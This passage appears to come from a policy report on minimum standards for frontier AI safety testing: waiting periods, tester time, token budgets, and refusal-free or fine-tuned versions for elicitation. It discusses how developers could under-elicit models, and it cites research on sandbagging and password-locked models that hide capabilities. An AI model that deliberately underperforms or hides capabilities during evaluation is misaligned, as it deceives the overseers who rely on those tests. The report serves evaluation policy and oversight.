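A minimum that applies only before public release comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company's internal use of a model could be dangerous, and that thieves could steal the weights before release. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the developer can use the model to build a stronger one during the delay.

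*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for this earlier stage. It applies to checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during or after training. The developer sends an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For the next X calendar days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. A legislature would initially set X at 10 and might later raise it to 90. Wang expects X to grow because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies work together or a model keeps memories over a long task.

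The hash fixes both the start date and the version. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the developer cannot file an early checkpoint and then use a later one. The auditor doesn't need to hold the weights, but someone must check that the model running on the developer's computers matches the hash on file.

Developers could keep training during the wait. Wang considered a stricter rule that would also block training of the next checkpoint, but rejected it because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because research ideas would accumulate during the pause and all take effect at once when training resumed.

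The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This comparison stops a developer from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements. Suppose "substantially" means 10 points on some test, and the last model to wait scored 40. A successor that scores 46 would be exempt. If the next model scores 52, it would be covered because it is 12 points above the model that waited, even though it is only 6 above its predecessor. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

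Wang has not specified the penalty for a developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt, or how quickly the legislature or a standards body must confirm an emergency permission. Deciding whether a model is "substantially more capable" requires elicitation, so a developer that under-elicits its model may conclude that no wait applies. A new scaffold can also make a model much more capable without changing its weights, so the hash would stay the same and the developer would not have to wait again.

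Fixing a flaw restarts the minimum testing period. If testers find a problem on day 8 and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the repaired checkpoint has a new hash and needs another 10 days of testing. This protects against repairs that introduce new problems, but also gives the developer a reason to leave small flaws unfixed.

A wait of X days does not guarantee X days of testing for each checkpoint. Suppose X is 10 and a developer files a new checkpoint every day. After the first ten days, ten checkpoints are always waiting, and one becomes available to staff each day. If ten testers divide their time equally, each checkpoint gets the equivalent of one tester for ten days. A developer that filed a single checkpoint could give it all ten testers for the same period. Testers can reuse much of their work because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, but the filing date of a hash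 does not show how much effort went into testing.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a related rule on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment. It may increase this over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026).

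Anthropic's 14-day wait limits use of the model but does not require anyone to test it. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company's safety and security staff can still work with the model during the wait. Testers could therefore use that time for elicitation. Fourteen calendar days contain ten business days, half of the Code's figure. Wang's initial ten calendar days would contain six to eight business days.

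Häggström considers 14 days far too short to avert a catastrophe. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to an existing model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly less capable. If that is right, a waiting period is a weak way to slow AI development, but for the same reason it gives testers time without holding up progress much.

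### How long testers have had

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report describes shorter testing periods than the Code does. Developers can finish mostly automated tests within days, and these tests are often enough for models that are behind the frontier or only slightly better than their predecessors. For a model near a capability threshold, an assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if early results need investigation. The work includes automated and manual tests, technical analysis and expert review, and sometimes several rounds of improving the elicitation.

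A couple of weeks is about ten business days. This is less than the Code's 20 partly because the Forum counts from when testers receive the model, while the Code includes time to design the tests. A company with its tests ready in advance could fit both descriptions.

Also in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". GPT-4 may have received less than six months of testing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch, but the GPT-4 system card does not state how long they had access.

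The dates for later models are more precise. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the test periods that developers and outside testers had published. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives the main entries from September 2024 to April 2026, with approximate conversions to business days. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit.

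| Model | Outside tester | Period | Business days | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | Many failures still looked fixable when access ended |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | Covers most of the work, not all of it |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 15 | METR described the period as "only three weeks" |
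| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | Preliminary results due six days before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Under a week | Under 5 | Early snapshot, short notice |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | Preliminary findings ten days after the first checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 | Period covers testing before release only |
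| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Included at least two to three days of attempts to misuse the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Very short period |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | Two pre-release checkpoints, biology only |

None of these testers worked for 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received the first checkpoint four weeks (20 business days) before release and worked on the evaluation for three of those weeks. A rule also has to specify whether it counts business days or calendar days. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which agree only if OpenAI counted business days.

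Testing periods grew between early 2025 and GPT-5, then became shorter again for several models, so the decline was not steady. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is an earlier exception. Outside testers worked on various snapshots of it from early March, about two and a half months before launch, though nobody has published how long each tester had.

The most serious result of a short testing period may be that an evaluator reaches no conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch, and a second on 26 January. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

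In eight of the eleven entries, outside testers had six business days or fewer. That is within the Forum's range for a model near a threshold, but less than a third of the Code's figure. The Code's figure is only an example, so the short periods since July 2025 do not prove a breach of the Code. Nor do these entries prove that the developers tested too little, because their own teams may have started earlier and worked longer. The record also omits developers that published no dates.

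### What a day of testing measures

Calendar days measure how long testers could have worked, but the amount of work also depends on the number of testers. One engineer working for 20 days supplies 20 tester-days, and 20 engineers supply 400. In the earlier example of a criminal group with €1 million, testers needed 168 tester-days to match the attackers. The lone engineer would do about an eighth of that work and the team more than twice as much, yet both would meet the same minimum in calendar days.

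Extra people cannot fully replace time, because elicitation proceeds in rounds and testers cannot repair a failure they have not yet seen. If *D* is the number of days available, *f* the days needed for set-up and the final report, and *r* the length of a round, the number of complete rounds is:

(*D* − *f*) / *r*, rounded down

Suppose set-up and reporting take seven days and each round of repairs takes three. A team with 20 days can complete four rounds, but a team with ten can complete only one, so halving the time removes three-quarters of the repair work. A team with five days cannot finish set-up and reporting, so it has to do both less thoroughly and report the results of its first attempt. A larger team could read transcripts faster, but a task that takes the model two days would still take two days.

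This is the best technical reason for a minimum in days. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could finish elicitation within a month, which suggests that 20 business days is a sensible rough minimum for a team whose tools already work. That only weakly supports the exact number, and the right number will change. The Forum expects automation to shorten assessments, and AI agents that read transcripts and rewrite scaffolds overnight would shorten each round. Wang expects testing periods to lengthen as models take on longer tasks. Both could be right if each round needs less human work but more running time.

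### How a developer could meet the minimum without trying

Suppose a developer gives one engineer an early checkpoint 20 business days before launch. The engineer spends two days running last year's automated tests, 17 days on other work and one day writing a report. Meanwhile, the training team keeps training the model, which gains skills that the tested checkpoint lacked. The developer can still truthfully announce that it tested for 20 business days.

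A staffing rule would close part of this gap. It could require 20 business days and, for example, 160 tester-days from people with relevant experience who have no other duties during that time. The Code already lists indicative qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. A regulator would also have to define who counts as a tester. Otherwise, a developer could reach 160 by including managers who only attended meetings.

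The testing period also needs a defined start. It should begin when testers have a working connection to the model, the tools they need and a version that does not refuse requests, and it should pause if access fails. Otherwise a team could lose its first week to broken accounts and still appear to have had the full period. Design work on an older model is useful, but a rule could count it separately so that it does not reduce the time spent testing the new one.

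The model version is the hardest condition to set. Testing only the final weights gives the clearest result, but every late change would restart a four-week period. The Forum reports that some developers are exploring testing a nearby snapshot instead, then using automated measurements to check that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. It considers these techniques not yet reliable. As a compromise, testers could spend 15 days on a late checkpoint and five on the final model, and start again if the final model does better on a dangerous task than chance can explain. An auditor could use Wang's hashes to confirm which version the testers had in each part.

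Each condition makes the rule harder to evade but also harder to check. An auditor can compare dates in minutes, but needs staff records, interviews and access logs to confirm that eight people worked full time. Even a well-staffed team with the right model may allow it too few tokens per attempt, so the rule would need a separate minimum for that.

### Protection from a launch date

Defenders of a minimum can accept that it is crude, but they argue that it is easy to verify and protects testers when their bargaining position is weakest. Near a launch, a tester who asks for another week is asking the company to disappoint customers and perhaps let a competitor release first. If the law already guarantees that week, the tester doesn't have to persuade the company to grant it.

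The record partly supports this reply. Anthropic said AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was arranged at "fairly short notice". Anthropic's teams also once spent three extra days on elicitation. This counted as a failure to comply with the company's first policy, which set a deadline for tests, whereas a minimum would have allowed the extra days.

A minimum can also lead a developer in a hurry to cut corners in other ways. The developer might hand over an unfinished checkpoint to start the clock, or end testing on day 20 even though the scores are still rising. Although the Code requires "at least" 20 days, a manager could still argue that 20 days is all the team needs.

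The case for a minimum number of testing days is strongest for outside testers, who cannot set their own schedule and have often had a week or less. Developers' own teams and embedded evaluators can follow a model throughout training. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun to host them. For both groups, a guaranteed number of days matters less than the freedom to keep testing after a disappointing result.

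A regulator could also require the minimum only when a developer claims that its model is below the capability threshold, rather than for every release. A developer that gave its testers only five days could still launch the model, but it would have to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold and add the stronger protections. This would give the developer a reason to allow more testing time whenever it expected testers to find that the model was below the threshold.

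## Minimum compute and token budgets

A team can spend 20 days testing a model and still give it too little compute on each task. Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use. If the agent reaches the cap before finishing, they stop the run and record a failure. A compute standard would set a minimum for that cap, or a rule for determining it.

### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Testers can use test-time compute serially or in parallel. Serial use means one long run, in which the agent can explore and can notice and correct its mistakes. Parallel use means several shorter attempts that each start from scratch, and the task usually counts as solved if any of them succeeds.

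A rule that required only "10 million tokens per task" would let testers make either one long run or ten attempts of 1 million tokens each, and the choice can change the result. If the model needs at least 4 million tokens to finish a hacking task, all ten short attempts will fail, though one long run might succeed. But if each short attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of the ten will probably succeed.

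*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) compared giving one run the whole token budget with splitting it across ten runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, splitting the budget raised average success from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it raised average success only from 67% to 70%. Ten runs beat a single run there only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. On the maths problems of FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

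### Capability curves

A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute it may use. Testers can get every point from one run of the model at the highest budget, by recording how much compute each success took and calculating what the score would have been under lower caps. A run that succeeds after 6 million tokens counts as a failure under a 5 million cap and a success under a 10 million cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, favours this method because it compares the same model on the same run. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower cap, which may be false if the agent has access to its remaining token count.

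If a model's score is still rising at the highest budget tested, that score is only a lower bound on its capability. In *More compute, more capability*, a summary of its research from mid-2026, AISI therefore asks evaluators to report the curve of scores across budgets instead of a single number. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, also wants developers' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use at high compute.

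Readers often cannot tell which point on the curve a developer has reported. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of benchmark results, including system cards and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit.

### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published results from running AI agents on their private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's software compressed the record of earlier work so that agents could continue after filling their context windows, and Irregular used a similar method.

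Models released in November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones, and gained more from them than older models did. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

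McFadyen and colleagues then tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the software told the model whether an answer was correct. In the other, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The model could keep submitting answers, and the run counted as a success if any was right. This setup suits hacking tasks, because a real attacker can see whether an exploit works. It is more generous on exam questions, because nobody in real use would tell the model to guess again.

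AISI reports gains of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on academic questions with up to 5 million. These are probably relative gains, where 25% would raise a score from 40% to 50%, because the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by only 11.9 percentage points over a much wider range, from 64,000 tokens to 5 million.

Most of the gain on software tasks comes within the budgets that public tests already use. Converted to tokens, the usual limits run from about 0.9 to 7.3 million on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and from 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Budgets above these ranges added 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. A developer could miss a lot by testing at the low end, but testing at the high end would miss little that this method can find.

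The clearest case is "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Testers with a cap of 10 million tokens would have reported no completed attacks by either model.

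Even 100 million tokens may be too few for some work. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not.

### An eight-hour threshold

AISI also estimated how a model's time horizon changes with the token budget, using an 80% success threshold instead of METR's 50%. For the best models on its hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million.

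Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a horizon of 8 hours. At 2.5 million tokens, it can make a rule-out claim with six hours to spare. At 50 million, the same model is six hours over. If the horizon grows as a constant power of the budget *B*, in millions of tokens, the two estimates give:

horizon = 2 × (*B* / 2.5)^0.65 hours

The model then crosses the threshold at about 21 million tokens, so a developer with a smaller cap would conclude that the model was below the threshold.

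The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it exceeds AISI's longest task, which takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. A fitted horizon can also be misleading about particular tasks. Even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of those six tasks on every attempt, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed the cap. For a threshold of eight hours, these results are better evidence than a curve fitted mainly to shorter tasks.

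AISI keeps the low cap in its regular measurements because a constant budget makes successive models comparable, and because without the cap models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But a budget suited to comparing models can be far too small for a rule-out claim. The cap also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

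### Where extra tokens did not help

On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The models had no tools on HealthBench and little way to tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

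However, HealthBench scores rose with parallel attempts. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median. Models succeeded on 50% of the questions with one run, and at least one of ten runs sharing the same total budget succeeded on 78%. A user would still have to recognise a good answer among the ten.

The models also used little of the larger budget. The software ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, which stopped nearly all HealthBench runs before the limit. The curve is therefore flat because the models ran out of different answers, not because they worked for millions of tokens without improving.

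More reasoning can lower a score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open-weight models on competition maths and found that accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. AISI's curves cannot show such a fall, because a run counts as correct once it has produced a correct answer, whatever the model submits later.

A written biology test may behave more like HealthBench than a hacking test. If so, testers would learn more from many separate attempts than from a very high token limit. A minimum budget would therefore have to vary with the type of task and specify how testers should divide the tokens among attempts.

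### Budgets fixed in advance

The simplest rule is a fixed minimum, such as 50 million tokens per attempt. An auditor can check it in the logs, though a developer could meet it with a poor scaffold that wastes most of the tokens. AISI's results give some support for a minimum of 50 million in hacking tests of early 2026 models, but none for HealthBench and little for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget to 30 million hardly changed the score.

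The rule must also define which tokens count. AISI's totals include everything the model reads as well as everything it writes, and an agent may reread much of its earlier work at every step. Suppose it reads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step. It will use 50 million tokens in about 500 steps, but will have written only half a million. If one developer counts all tokens and another counts only those the model writes, the second must run its agent for about 100 times as many steps to reach the same total.

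Models also differ in how much they achieve per token. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on a test of defensive security work with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. Any fixed minimum will also become outdated. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, finds that the largest budget a model can use productively has grown over time.

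A regulator could instead require a multiple of normal use, for example ten times the tokens that customers' agents typically spend on a task. The requirement would rise automatically as customers gave agents longer tasks. But its size depends on which customers the developer counts. If a typical chat takes 5,000 tokens and a typical coding job takes 5 million, the requirement could be 50 million tokens or only 50,000, which is far too few for a hacking test. The developer would have to base the requirement on the most demanding common use of the model, and even that may have little to do with how much compute an attacker would spend.

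Benchmarks also need very different multiples of the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues found substantial gains on Humanity's Last Exam at 78 times the usual budget, but almost none on HealthBench at 625 times.

### Stopping when the curve is flat

Testers can avoid choosing the number in advance by raising the budget until the score stops improving. If *s*(*B*) is the score at budget *B*, and *ε* is the smallest gain that matters, they stop when:

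*s*(2*B*) − *s*(*B*) < *ε*

AISI is working on a standard of this kind, which it calls a "minimum informative budget". It plans to check whether a model's reach, meaning the set of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach if at least two of five runs solved it, so a single lucky success was not enough. AISI had not posted a finished definition of the budget on its blog by late November 2026.

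The rule adapts to the model and the task, but a temporary plateau can make it fail. Suppose a test contains some tasks that take a model up to 5 million tokens, others that take more than 20 million, and none in between. The capability threshold is 50%, and *ε* is one percentage point.

| Budget per attempt | Score | Gain from doubling |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5 million | 29% | – |
| 5 million | 36% | 7 points |
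| 10 million | 36% | 0 |
| 20 million | 36% | 0 |
| 40 million | 47% | 11 points |
| 80 million | 52% | 5 points |

The testers see no gain between 5 and 10 million tokens, so they stop and report 36%, which is 14 points below the threshold. With 80 million tokens, the model would have crossed it. Requiring two flat doublings in a row would not help, because the testers would stop at 20 million. Requiring three would make them continue, but that rule would also fail if the gap between short and long tasks were wider.

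"The Last Ones" would produce an extreme version of this plateau if testers counted only completed attacks. Every model would score zero at 1, 2 and 4 million tokens, so testers applying the rule would stop long before 30 million. AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes, which shows progress before the first full success. Testers could also plot separate curves for short and long tasks, or add tasks of intermediate length.

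The choice of *ε* depends on the size of the test. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. Their FrontierMath sample had 12 problems and 60 runs for each model in each condition. One extra success would add 1.7 points, so a single run could determine whether the curve counted as flat. Even if none of 60 independent runs succeeded late, the true rate of late success could be as high as 5%. Repeated runs on the same few problems are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is even larger.

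Some curves may not flatten at any budget that testers can afford. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving throughout that range, although the gains from increasing the budget eventually shrank. A rule that lets testers stop when the curve flattens therefore needs an upper limit on the budget. For misuse, the natural limit is the most that the assumed attackers could spend. If testers run out of money below that limit while the curve is still rising, the developer has not ruled out the capability unless it can show that the remaining gains would be smaller than its margin.

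Irregular proposed another way to choose a budget, based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when agents use most of the extra tokens on runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

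The token budget that minimises tokens per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be too low for a rule-out claim. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt, and 30 succeed with a cap of 50 million. If every attempt uses its full budget, each success takes 50 million tokens on average at the lower cap and about 167 million at the higher one. Testers who minimised tokens per success would choose the lower cap and miss a third of the successes. An attacker who needed to break into one particular target might be willing to use the larger budget.

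AISI has also released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimated score is precise or stable enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved 57% to 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when success is rarer than 1%, because a single success may be what testers need to find. A precise score at 2.5 million tokens is still no evidence of what the model would do with 50 million. But testers could use the saved compute for longer runs, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on the same statistical problem, suggests moving compute to tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

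### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

The simplest prediction assumes that each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points to the score. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The criminal group in the earlier example could afford 830 million tokens for each of 100 tasks, which is about four more doublings. If that rate held, the group would reach about 52%, above a 50% threshold, even though the developer had tested with 50 million tokens per attempt.

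The prediction could be too high or too low. *When Agents Slow Down* found that gains shrink at high budgets, so a straight-line prediction may overestimate the score. A larger budget may also let the model complete a group of long tasks for the first time, which can't be predicted from low-budget runs because the model fails those tasks every time.

Average scores are easier to predict than results on particular tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran models on 134 tasks, with three 12-hour attempts for each model and task. Progress on individual tasks varied widely, but the averages followed smooth S-shaped curves. Predictable averages would help a developer whose threshold is an average score, but they would be much less useful if the model became dangerous by succeeding at one particular task.

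Testers can predict the effect of repeated short attempts more easily than that of a long run, because they can estimate the chance of success from a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest probabilities in such a sample to forecast behaviour that is too rare to observe directly. In a long run, the risk of failure may change as the agent works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a time-horizon curve cannot reveal this change, because it mixes differences between tasks with changes during each task. To measure the change, testers have to run the same task repeatedly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses models' performance with different levels of hints to improve forecasts of benchmark accuracy, but its forecasts are for other models in a family rather than for larger test budgets.

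A developer might also estimate the necessary budget from how long a task takes a human. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. It reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not specify which variable has the exponent. If *h* is human time and *n* is tokens, the relationship could be either of these:

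*n* ∝ *h*^0.7 to *h*^1.0, or *h* ∝ *n*^0.7 to *n*^1.0

AISI's examples favour the version with the exponent on tokens. AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. If the exponent were on human time, an hour-long task would take at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so 5,000 tokens would become at most 300,000. With an exponent of 0.7 on tokens, the increase is about 350-fold, from 5,000 tokens to 1.7 million. The horizon estimates also fit this version, since a 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, which implies an exponent of 0.65.

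The minimum depends on whether the exponent applies to human time or to tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, an eight-hour task needs about 4 times as many tokens as a one-hour task in the first case and about 20 times as many in the second. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, and tasks that no agent has solved cannot appear in the data. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, the relationship is better used to spot budgets that are clearly too small than to calculate a legal minimum.

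### "Adequate compute budgets" in the Code

The Code requires signatories to give their evaluation teams "adequate compute budgets" but sets no number of tokens. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), about an article that its AI Office co-wrote, says that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science may eventually offer more detail. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's members plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

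Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, which helps define what counts as "adequate". AISI has shown publicly that agents solve some hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. A developer that capped a frontier model at 2 million tokens and reported a low hacking score would now struggle to defend that budget as adequate. It would have a stronger case if it published a curve of score against tokens used, because the AI Office could see whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

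Outside evaluators should receive compute budgets too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A large budget is of little use if testers cannot use it before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limits. For example, running 100 tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 25 billion tokens. At a limit of a million tokens a minute, that would take 17 days of continuous running, and most outside testers in the published record had the model for about a week. A minimum token budget for outside testers would therefore need a matching minimum access speed.

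## Requiring fine-tuning and models without refusals

A larger token budget does not help if the model refuses the task, and it may not help if no ordinary prompt brings out the skill. Two further proposals would change the model that testers use. One would have developers test a helpful-only version, which does not refuse, and the other would have them fine-tune the model for the skill under test. The two correct different errors, and a developer can do one without the other, though people often merge them.

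A helpful-only version lets testers tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to do a task. Skill training addresses abilities that even a willing model does not show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) says that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself, such as a translation prompt that includes a French-English dictionary. If testers don't know the right prompt, they will miss the capability, but fine-tuning may bring it out without their having to find that prompt.

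### What the proposals ask for

METR requires basic, general fine-tuning, so a model could complete it and still not show a specialised skill. METR treats refusals separately, as spurious failures.

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to keep less restricted versions of their models for testing, which it calls "low-refusal models." It treats fine-tuning these versions for the capabilities of concern as optional. It accepts that the case for keeping them could weaken if developers learn to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

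Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says developers should test models without safety measures that suppress their capabilities, to set an upper bound on risk. It leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code's rules on access for outside evaluators mention the version or versions of a model "with the fewest safety mitigations".

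### Whether a developer must build a version without refusals

The Code's access rule probably does not oblige a developer to build a helpful-only version. "Fewest" refers to the versions the developer has, so a developer with only one version could comply by providing it. The Code's state-of-the-art rule for elicitation puts more pressure on developers, because if refusals lower a score and other developers routinely remove them, a developer that leaves them in will struggle to defend its test.

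It could still avoid building the version if refusals are too rare to matter. Let *s* be the score, *r* the share of questions that the model refuses and *T* the threshold. Removing the refusals cannot lift the score above the threshold if:

*s* + *r* < *T*

Counting every refusal as correct leaves Astra's score below the threshold on laboratory protocols but raises it above the threshold on hands-on laboratory knowledge. In the second case, evaluators can determine whether the model is below the threshold only by testing a version that answers the questions. The check also misses vague or incomplete answers that aren't open refusals.

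A company that already trains frontier models can build a version that doesn't refuse requests with fairly little extra work. OpenAI made one from its open-weight model gpt-oss with an extra stage of training and modest adjustments. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a difficult science test.

Removing refusals can also damage a model's performance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models to stop refusing. Refusals soon became rare, but scores on most other tests fell. An auditor who checked only the refusal rate would have accepted these models for testing, although their scores understated what the originals could do. Developers should therefore compare the helpful-only version with the release version on harmless tasks, and use the release version's score wherever it is higher.

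### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone can modify the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that rigorous testing should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. The researchers assumed an attacker who could not have built such a model from scratch but had strong technical skills, relevant training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

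The researchers removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward.

The biology scores rose substantially. On long written questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert score of about 20%. On faulty laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version stayed below the expert score of 54% even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing.

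Training the model on 264 exercises barely raised its hacking scores, and its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, it completed no attacks unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too soon.

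OpenAI compared the results with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below its High level in both fields. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It scored about the same as o3 on average in tests run with SecureBio, and never beat it on the hacking tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training.

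This is good evidence about an attacker with similar methods, but it does not firmly limit what other attackers could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and more training on biology texts might have added knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They did not fine-tune competing open-weight models, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get.

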